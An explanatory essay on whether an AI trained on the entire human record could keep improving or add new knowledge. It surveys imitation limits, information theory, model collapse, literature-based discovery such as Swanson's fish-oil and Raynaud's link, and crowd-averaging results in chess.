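# Would an AI that knew everything humans know stop improving? Knowledge, discovery and the measurement of intelligence

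## What the question asks

The general AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants learn first from what people have written. Developers collect books, scientific papers, computer code and most of the public web, and train a program on this material until it can produce similar text. The human record, meaning everything people have written down or otherwise stored that a machine could train on, is very large but finite at any given time. If a system had absorbed all of it, what would it have left to learn, and where could further improvement come from?

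"Stop improving" can mean at least three things, and the answer may differ for each. The system might learn no more facts from the record of human knowledge, because it already has them all. It might stop getting better at tasks such as proving theorems or repairing software. Or it might add nothing to the record, producing only what was already there in some form.

A cook who owns one cookbook and knows it by heart has no more facts to get from it. But she may still be a poor cook on the day she finishes memorising it, and a year of making dinners will make her a much better one without any new reading. One evening, with no cream in the house, she might thicken a sauce with ground almonds and write down a recipe that the book lacks. People can also gain skill without adding to what is known, as plenty of students do for years.

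The cook has an advantage over a pile of text because she tastes what she makes. If she couldn't, it is much less clear that a year of making dinners would help her. Much of the argument about AI concerns what could give a machine the same kind of feedback.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text, and which can then produce it. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, set out the mechanics. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. The probability of a whole text of n tokens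 is then the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, gradually changes the model's adjustable numbers to make the texts in the training set as probable as possible. The result is a base model, which writes by drawing a token from its own predictions, appending it, and predicting again. A base model may need to learn a great deal about the world to predict well, but its score rises only as its predictions come closer to what people wrote, mistakes included.

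Later stages of training change the target. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The score may come from people who compare answers or from a verifier, which is anything that can tell a good output from a bad one, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, the rules of a game or a cook's sense of taste. For example, a model can write out many attempts at a mathematics problem. Software checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. The rules of Go were the verifier for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

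This kind of training has grown quickly. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that the standard recipe at the start of 2025 was pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers was added during the year as a major new stage. He observed that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work, without anyone having programmed them to. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise found that gains in capability come increasingly from work done after pretraining. But Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the "reasoning" models built with large amounts of verifier training still use large amounts of human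 feedback.

Whether such an AI would stop improving depends on where its training score comes from. In pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts text that already exists. A verifier checks the output itself, so it can give full marks to something nobody has ever written. The model may still not find such outputs, and a verifier can't help with problems whose answers it can't check.

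### Knowing an answer and working one out

Someone who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 knows one fact, while someone who can multiply can work out that fact and many others that no book lists. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, treated remembering a fact and working it out as the two ends of a continuum, with generalising, drawing analogies and observation in between. A stored fact is often the result of an earlier search, saved because searching again would take a lot of work. And a search has to start from something already known, even if that is only a method for searching.

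Their example is Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem, it had to find how the atoms of a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N were arranged. The limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading mass spectrograph data reduced the number to 1,284,792, and chemical first principles reduced it to 1,074,648. When the programmers added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, one candidate remained.

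Dendral derived that answer, which it did not have stored, from general rules that chemists already knew and measurements of one sample. So someone could derive more answers from the record than are written in it. It is harder to say how many more, and how many of them are worth having.

### Kinds of novelty

If a system produces something that was not in the record, it still matters how new that thing is. Researchers often use a scale from the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose *Creativity in a Nutshell* first separates an idea that is new to the person who has it from an idea that is new in history. Suppose a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She has been imaginative, although Shakespeare had the idea first. It is very hard to give a language model this kind of credit, since it has almost certainly been trained on *Macbeth*.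 Being new in history is the stricter standard, and the one that bears on whether a machine adds to the record.

Boden then distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. This is the same as recombination, the joining of ideas that already exist separately in the record.

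Another is to explore what she calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, and find something the rules always allowed, such as a new limerick. Some spaces hold far more than others. People have played every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times. Chess is finite but astronomically large, and nobody will ever write every possible limerick. A machine confined to existing styles of thought could therefore run out of new things to find in one field but not come close in another.

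The third way is to change the space. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé and benzene. If every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string have open ends, which opened up aromatic chemistry and occupied chemists for many years. The strongest claims about machine originality concern this kind of conceptual leap, to a new basic idea or assumption that does not follow from existing ones by deduction or by finding patterns in data.

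The scale does not rank ideas by worth. Boden holds that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploration, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces they had opened in rare moments. There is also no sharp line between exploring a space and changing it. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental, and two competent mathematicians who agree on every step of a proof could still disagree about that.

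In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas, the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers. A program could combine ideas endlessly, but picking out the combinations worth keeping took knowledge about the world that no program then had. Pretraining has since supplied much of that knowledge, and the obstacle now looks much smaller.

Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents built on language models (programs that run a model in a loop and let it use tools) already combine and explore, but they deny that such agents can transform a space. They argue that an agent stays inside the human way of doing things because it picks each step by predicting what is likely to come next. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern across simpler expressions and proposing a general rule, and they class this as extending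 a known pattern. They made this judgement no later than April 2026, before some of the year's largest mathematical results. They grant that later training could push a model away from the human pattern. This exception may be bigger than they allow, because reinforcement learning against a verifier can do this and is the part of training that has grown fastest. They also concede that testing for transformation may be an unsolvable problem, which makes their denial hard to check.

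### The frontier of what humans know

Lenat and Feigenbaum came to this question long before it applied to any machine. Their main thesis, the Knowledge Principle, was that a program performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. They defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. They considered the program Dendral intelligent because its knowledge of chemistry reduced the number of possibilities it had to search. François Chollet, a more recent AI researcher, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

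They thought the benefit of more facts depends on how much knowledge a program already has. On any one task, they argued, a program needs a minimum of knowledge even to state the problem. After that, each added piece helps more than the last until the program reaches the level of a competent practitioner. Further knowledge mostly covers rare cases, and past the level of a full expert it adds even less. Gains in ability can therefore shrink while there are still plenty of facts to learn. They made an exception for knowledge from distant fields, which can suddenly become useful through an analogy.

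Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their view of discovery from two of Lenat's programs. AM began with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprises, which led Lenat to build a successor, Eurisko. Both programs eventually stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small stock of knowledge each had started with, and compared it to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. They concluded that the more a learner knows, the faster it learns.

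They drew this as a graph, with the amount a system already knows on the horizontal axis and the rate at which it can learn more on the vertical axis. One curve shows the rate at which programmers can enter knowledge by hand, which is roughly flat. A second shows learning by discovery, which barely rises on the left, where AM and Eurisko were, and then climbs faster and faster as knowledge accumulates. The third shows learning from other people, by conversation or reading. It overtakes discovery once the system is fluent in a language, because being told something is quicker than rediscovering it. A vertical line marked F shows the frontier of what humanity knows. At F, hand entry and learning from people both stop because people have nothing more to teach the system, and only discovery continues.

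The plan that followed had three stages. People would hand-code a broad base of common knowledge, the system would then learn by reading, and finally it would go past the frontier by doing its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that the coding and the reading might take about a decade each. Lenat spent the rest of his career on the first stage, in a project called Cyc, which never reached the third. The two men were wrong to believe that learning could not carry a machine through the early part of the graph, since pretraining has done so without a hand-coded base. The argument about F does not depend on how the machine gets there, because a learner whose only source is other people has nothing more to learn once it knows what they know.

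The single line is a simplification. No one person is at F, and a real system will reach the edge of human knowledge in some fields while it is still behind in others. More importantly, Lenat and Feigenbaum deliberately left open whether the discovery curve bends up or down beyond the frontier. They wrote that no one would find out until a program had crossed it. Their paper contains reasons for either result. In their theory, discovery speeds up with knowledge. But in a passage about parallel computers, they remark that a million people working on cancer would not cure it in a fraction of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments are worth doing next.

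The question has four main answers today. The first is that a system that learns from the human record cannot surpass it. The second is that recombining the record already goes beyond it, because the record contains connections that nobody has drawn. The third is that search and self-play can go beyond the record wherever a verifier can check the results. In self-play, a system generates its own practice by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. The fourth is that new knowledge has to come from contact with the world. Supporters of these answers disagree about whether AI's recent mathematical results contain new ideas, what tests of knowledge and of originality measure, and whether progress past the frontier would stop, slow down or speed up.

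## The view that the human record is a ceiling

The first answer is that the human record is a ceiling, as Lenat and Feigenbaum thought it was for learning by reading. The modern argument is more exact because pretraining has a mathematical goal, so we can work out what a model that fully reached it would be like. Supporters add that a machine can't get past the limit by reasoning further about what it has read or by training on text it writes itself.

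### Imitation

Pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to texts people wrote. Developers track its progress with the cross-entropy, which is the average of log 1/q(x) over human texts x, where q(x) is the probability the model gave to that text. Lower is better. If p stands for the true probabilities of human text, the cross-entropy is a sum of two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p‖q)

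H(p), the entropy of human text, is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and training can't reduce it. D(p‖q), the divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities, q, are from the true ones, p. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical. So a model gets the best possible score when it produces each piece of text with the same probability as people do.

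Suppose 70% of the people who have written about some question gave the right answer and 30% gave the same wrong one, and nothing earlier in their texts shows which group a writer belongs to. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits per answer. A better-informed model that gives the right answer 90% gets 1.10 bits, which is a worse score. A model that gave it 100% would get an infinitely bad score, because it would have ruled out something that people do write. Training therefore drags a model that knows more than its sources back to their level. (A user who always took the model's most probable answer would still do better here than the average writer.)

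*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rejects the imitation argument on the grounds that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. The paper borrows an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that has to predict the name the detective is about to reveal must work it out from the clues. Similarly, a chemist can copy a column of measurements from an instrument without being able to predict any of them, while a model that learns the chemistry will predict them better.

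They tested the idea on a small scale. A short program produced sequences of 512 symbols using a table that set how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate any of it. A language model given only part of the table learned to estimate the rest from the earlier symbols in the sequence. Its error fell to the level that theory predicts for a learner using both the given part and the earlier symbols. By imitating the program, the model had learned a method that the program did not contain. In another experiment, the hidden information was much harder to infer, and the computing needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Some abilities needed for perfect prediction may therefore be out of reach in practice.

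A model may also have an ability without using it. A model that can solve murder mysteries may go on writing ordinary ones, because it still scores better in training for text that resembles human writing.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, claimed in a June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", that generative AI cannot make real discoveries if it learns by supervised learning, which means learning to match given examples. He called this claim "new and possibly controversial", according to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026). He opened the talk with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of work new and good, then adds that the good parts aren't new and the new parts aren't good.

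Sutton thinks the joke fits language models because of how they produce text. When a model follows its training data, its output is good because the data are good. A random draw can take it away from the data and produce something new, but nothing has made that output good. Real discovery, he argued, has three steps: variation, which produces different options; evaluation, which finds out which of them are good; and selective retention, which keeps the good ones and builds on them. Evolution and science both work this way. A purely generative model has plenty of variation but no evaluation, so it has no way to identify a valuable output if it produces one. He said of such a novelty that "it flickers away and is lost", as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*.

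A model that has learned to multiply can give the right product of two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. It doesn't copy the answer from an example or pick it at random, but applies a rule that holds across the data. Sutton's choice between following the data and being random leaves out this case. He could fairly say that this is a modest kind of novelty, the sort that Boden calls exploring a space, and that nobody should trust the answer without checking it. But an output can be new and good even if nothing has evaluated it.

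Sutton exempts several systems from his criticism, including AlphaGo; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software then checks; and Claude Code, in which a language model from Anthropic writes and runs programs. In each, success depends on something other than text prediction, such as winning a game, producing a valid proof or writing a program that works. He also names AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That example is hard to reconcile with his claim because AlphaFold learned mainly by supervised training on shapes that laboratories had already measured.

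The inclusion of Claude Code points to the main objection, that current language models no longer fit Sutton's description. Their developers also train them with reinforcement learning, and training against a verifier already combines variation, evaluation and selective retention. The Decoder reads Sutton as criticising only "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. On that reading he is right about base models, but his claim has little bearing on the products people now use.

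The Context defends him with a point from a commenter on the forum Hacker News. A model has to produce an answer at least once before a verifier can reward it, and it will almost never produce an answer that the base model gave a probability near zero. On this argument, reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do. The first step is sound, but the conclusion is weaker for long training runs, because each round makes some rare outputs common and the next round can start from there. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, began with random play and no human games, and became superhuman at chess. Experiments will have to show how far language models can improve this way.

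Sutton hasn't dismissed language models. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that they make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his colleague David Silver have argued for an "era of experience" in which AI learns mostly from its own actions. He criticizes today's models as much for not learning after training as for starting with imitation.

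### Information

A second argument for the ceiling applies to any computation on the record, whatever the training method. Let W be some fact about the world, X the record that people have made, and Y anything that a computer produces from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. It means that processing data cannot add information about the source of the data. Adding random choices to the processing doesn't help either.

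Suppose a village disappeared in the Middle Ages and left only a tax roll listing 40 households. A historian could estimate its population from what is known about households elsewhere, and an AI might do it better. But neither could work out how many children lived at the mill. A model would give a number if asked, but it would be a guess. The same goes for whether an untested drug is safe, if nothing in the record settles it. The inequality means that no model, present or future, can learn new facts about the world from thought alone.

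A limit set by the human record still allows more than it may seem to. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the recorded orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. The old observations of Uranus already contained information about Neptune that nobody had extracted. So the limit is everything the record implies about the world, which may be much more than anyone has concluded from it.

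The inequality hardly limits anything in mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms, and in Claude Shannon's information theory, something that follows with certainty carries no information. The number 8051 determines its prime factors, so telling people that they are 83 and 97 gives them no Shannon information. Most people would still have to do some work to find them, and for a well-chosen number with hundreds of digits, the work might be too much for any computer. Shannon's theory leaves out this work because it assumes an observer who has already drawn every conclusion. A proof can therefore settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for a century without adding any Shannon information.

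Kolmogorov complexity, another standard measure, has the same problem. It defines the information in something as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method fit in a short program, so whatever AlphaZero learned by running that program would count as almost no information, although it takes up megabytes and includes openings and strategies that surprised strong players. Finzi and colleagues conclude that both measures leave out what a learner with limited computing power gets from data. They propose a measure that captures it, called epiplexity.

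To define it, take all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits it takes to describe the data with that program's help. Then choose the program with the smallest total:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with that much time can find. The rest of the total, E[log 1/P*(X)], is called time-bounded entropy and measures what still looks random to that learner. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since there is nothing in it to learn. A string that repeats 01 over and over has very little of either.

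Computing can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produced a simple repeating pattern that the models learned almost at once. The models made no progress on rule 30, because the result looked random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computing to run, so the amount of computing used to produce data doesn't determine how much there is to learn from it.

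What a model learns from data can also depend on how the data are arranged. The same researchers trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final position last, so a model could get the position by following the moves. In the other, the final position came first, and the model had to work out which moves might have led to it. The two formats have the same total information under Shannon's theory, but the second was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on the second format did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

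This weakens the argument from information but does not refute it. As Finzi and colleagues say, epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is useful. They also calculate that the epiplexity of a fixed dataset levels off as computation increases, if the usual relations between computation, data and error hold. A learner that had extracted everything from the record would need more data, either from the world or from further computation.

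### Training on its own output

One way to get more data is to have a model write it. The case against this rests on model collapse, which became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data (early collapse), and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to that data (late collapse).

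Their main experiment used a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers, which they trained further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token passage, the model then wrote the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size for training the next generation. Later generations got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model from the first round of synthetic data mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the model from the fifth round wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

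The simplest case uses a bell curve instead of a language model. We draw 100 numbers from the curve, then fit a new bell curve to them using their average and their variance, which is their average squared distance from that average. Then we draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. The expected variance falls by 1% each round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value, and after 500 rounds it is below 1%.

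Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance the same from one round to the next, but the curve still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and the product of many such factors tends to shrink. If a sum of money grows by half or loses half with equal chance, each bet breaks even on average, but one gain and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the money. Over many bets, a few runs with large gains keep the average up while nearly all the others go to zero.

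Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, used the corrected formula to work out how fast this happens. The number of rounds before a bell curve collapses is roughly proportional to the number of samples per round, so a large sample delays collapse for a long time. They also studied how quickly words are lost from a simple model of word frequencies. If a word occurs λ times in the original text, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds, but for a word that occurs once, the guaranteed minimum is only about 10%. Losing rare material would be a serious problem for a system meant to go beyond human knowledge, because knowledge at the frontier of a field may appear in only a handful of papers.

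All these examples throw away the original data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, and had each one write a new set of stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original stories rose round after round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

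They also proved the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is instead multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error is 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. The terms shrink because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total at that point, and squaring the error squares this fraction. The protection was less complete for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still crept up when data accumulated, and details such as glasses went missing.

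Developers have no reason to delete the human record, so this reply deals with the most alarming version of collapse. Even the *Nature* paper found only minor damage when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on collapse and found eight definitions of it. Two research groups looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. They disagreed about whether the model had collapsed, because one group counted any increase in error as collapse and the other counted only an increase without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but they take the loss of rare data seriously.

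A model can also do without human data of its own if the models it learns from are reliable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) mathematically analyzes networks of models that learn from each other. In these networks, a model trained entirely on synthetic data avoids collapse as long as that data comes only from stable sources. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies much simplified networks, in which successive generations of learners can even settle on more orderly data.

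A model that keeps the original data and adds its own unfiltered writing may stay as good as it was, but Gerstgrasser's proof doesn't show that it would become better than the record. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Synthetic textbooks alone did notably worse, and mixtures that contained them showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The study covered only one round of synthetic data, so it doesn't show what would happen over many.

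Rephrasing is now routine. *BeyondWeb* (2025) applied it at the scale of trillions of tokens, and noted that OpenAI had presented synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text, which its makers mix with the original text to guard against collapse. A rewritten page gives a model the same facts in a form it can learn from more quickly, so rephrasing helps the model reach the limit of the human record but does not raise that limit.

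*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, takes the method to an extreme. Its researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning, and trained small models only on this text. Their model with about 600 million adjustable numbers came within 4.7 points of a similar-sized model from the Qwen family on multiple-choice tests, and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, despite using far less training text. But it did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge that the articles didn't cover. The experiment also doesn't show a model improving without help, because the programs that wrote the training text had learned from larger models and passed on some of those models' abilities.

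Synthetic data can take a model further than its sources only if something selects the good data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. They started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 examples. Without the verifier, the digits degenerated. The improvement is consistent with the data processing inequality, because each of the verifier's decisions adds information that the 500 digits did not contain.

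Yi and colleagues then proved that, in linear regression, such a loop moves the model's estimate towards the answer the verifier treats as correct and keeps it there. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the estimate ends up. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and can even reverse. A proof checker makes almost no mistakes about whether a proof is valid, so its errors would hardly hold a model back. When the verifier is another language model trained on the same human text, filtering can bring a weaker model up to the verifier's level but offers no obvious way to surpass it.

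## The view that the record holds more than anyone has drawn from it

Even if a machine could learn only what the record implies, it might still have plenty to find, because nobody has read more than a small fraction of the record. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) used about 12.9 million records from 1967 to 2003 in MEDLINE, an index of medical research. Someone who read 100 of them every day would need about 350 years to finish. Scientists mostly read within their own specialties, so two papers that together answer a question can go unconnected for decades, and a system trained on everything might be the first reader to have seen both.

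The library scholar Patrick Wilson had already noticed in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that a society can know something that none of its members know. He observed that a discovery from a century ago is still part of public knowledge even if nobody alive has looked at the publication that contains it.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that published research suggested a treatment for Raynaud's disease that nobody had noticed. In Raynaud's, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. A few researchers had reported that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. Others, who studied diet, had found that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The two groups did not cite each other, and neither had proposed treating Raynaud's with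 fish oil. Swanson called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

*EpiphaNet*, a later paper about software for finding such connections, gives the general pattern. One set of papers connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no paper connects A with C. In Swanson's case the chain was:

fish oil (A) → thinner blood and more flexible red cells (B) → fewer Raynaud's attacks (C)

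The second arrow is weaker than it looks, because researchers had shown only that Raynaud's patients tended to have thick blood, not that thick blood brings on the attacks. If the disease thickened the blood, or something else caused both, fish oil could thin a patient's blood without affecting the attacks. Rereading the papers could not settle this, so somebody had to give fish oil to patients.

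Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah did so in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, with neither patients nor doctors knowing which, and timed how long the patients could stand the cold before an attack began. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind not caused by another disease, benefited. Among those in whom the researchers could trigger an attack at the start, five of eleven on fish oil later had a visit at which the researchers could not, compared with one of nine on olive oil. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took an early report of the trial as support for his method.

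The trial is fairly weak support for fish oil. If the oil did nothing and the same six patients would have improved anyway, at least five of them would still have ended up in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time. There was also very little follow-up, and the connection seems to have interested people who study discovery more than people who treat Raynaud's. In 2004 Wren found only five papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of another syndrome.

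Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, doubted that the link between fish oil and Raynaud's had been undiscovered. They pointed to a 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues, *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*. Hospitals commonly list Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease, so on this view Swanson only applied a finding about a group of diseases to one disease in that group. But he does seem to have been the first to do so in print, and Kostoff and colleagues concede that the answer depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature.

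Swanson found other chains, including one from magnesium to migraine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists that one and several more. According to *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, the record can also hide a refutation that a theory's supporters have never come across, or weak evidence that would be convincing if anyone added it up.

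A bigger difficulty for the second answer is that unseen connections are too easy to find. Wren built a network of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other things of interest to medicine, and joined any two that appeared in the same record. This joined 10.9 million of about 6.4 billion possible pairs, or fewer than one in 500. Yet almost anything connects to almost anything else through some intermediate, partly because the word "blood" occurs in 17.5% of the records. When Wren ranked everything in the network by how many intermediates it shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th on a measure designed to favour specific connections over vague ones.

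Kostoff's group instead dropped the usual statistical filters and looked through about 270,000 phrases by eye. From papers published by 1985, they identified around 130 untested candidate treatments for Raynaud's, including agar-agar and guar gum. After two decades of work on Swanson's idea, they knew of no major benefit from it, though they still thought the idea was sound.

### Learning from a crowd

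A machine might also combine many people's answers to the same question, and so get more out of the record than its authors put in. The model described earlier gives a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%, because that is how often people give them. Users can change this split with a setting called temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the right answer 70% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 84%, and at 0.1 to more than 99.9%. At a low temperature the model almost always gives the answer that most writers give, instead of copying a writer picked at random, though it has learned nothing new.

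Majorities can be much more reliable than their members. Suppose 101 judges each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which has probability

C(101,51) × 0.6⁵¹ × 0.4⁵⁰ + C(101,52) × 0.6⁵² × 0.4⁴⁹ + … + 0.6¹⁰¹ ≈ 0.98

where C(101,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. So a crowd of mediocre judges is right about 98% of the time.

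All of this gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from one textbook and repeat its errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge. If they instead share a misconception on one question in five, and each is independently right 75% of the time on the rest, each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, and adding another thousand judges would not help. If each judge is independently right only 40% of the time, voting does harm, because the majority is right about 2% of the time.

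Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a language model can get this benefit without anyone holding a vote. They proved that if all the experts answer the same range of questions equally often, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them. Its answers are a mixture of theirs, so its average score is the average of their scores. At a low enough temperature, it can beat them all if the experts' most common answers are better than the best expert's.

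They then tried it with chess. They trained models with 50 million adjustable numbers on games from the website Lichess, written out as lists of moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

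At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%, so the first model should score at least that well against anyone it learned from. Most of the first model's improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonable moves until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way, so their mistakes are spread over many bad moves while many of them choose the same decent move.

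The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not become stronger than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the games were less diverse, and they did find less variety in the moves these players made in common positions. A player rated 1000 may be something like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes, because there are things about chess that he and others at his level don't know.

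So the experiment shows that an imitator can be better than the people it imitates, but it gives no reason to expect anything new to humanity, since many people already play chess at a 1500 rating. Zhang and colleagues warned readers not to take the result as evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement "skill denoising" and describes two others. In skill selection, different people know about different things, and the model learns to answer each question as the people who know about it would. In skill generalization, nobody knows the answer, but the model can work it out by combining things that different people know.

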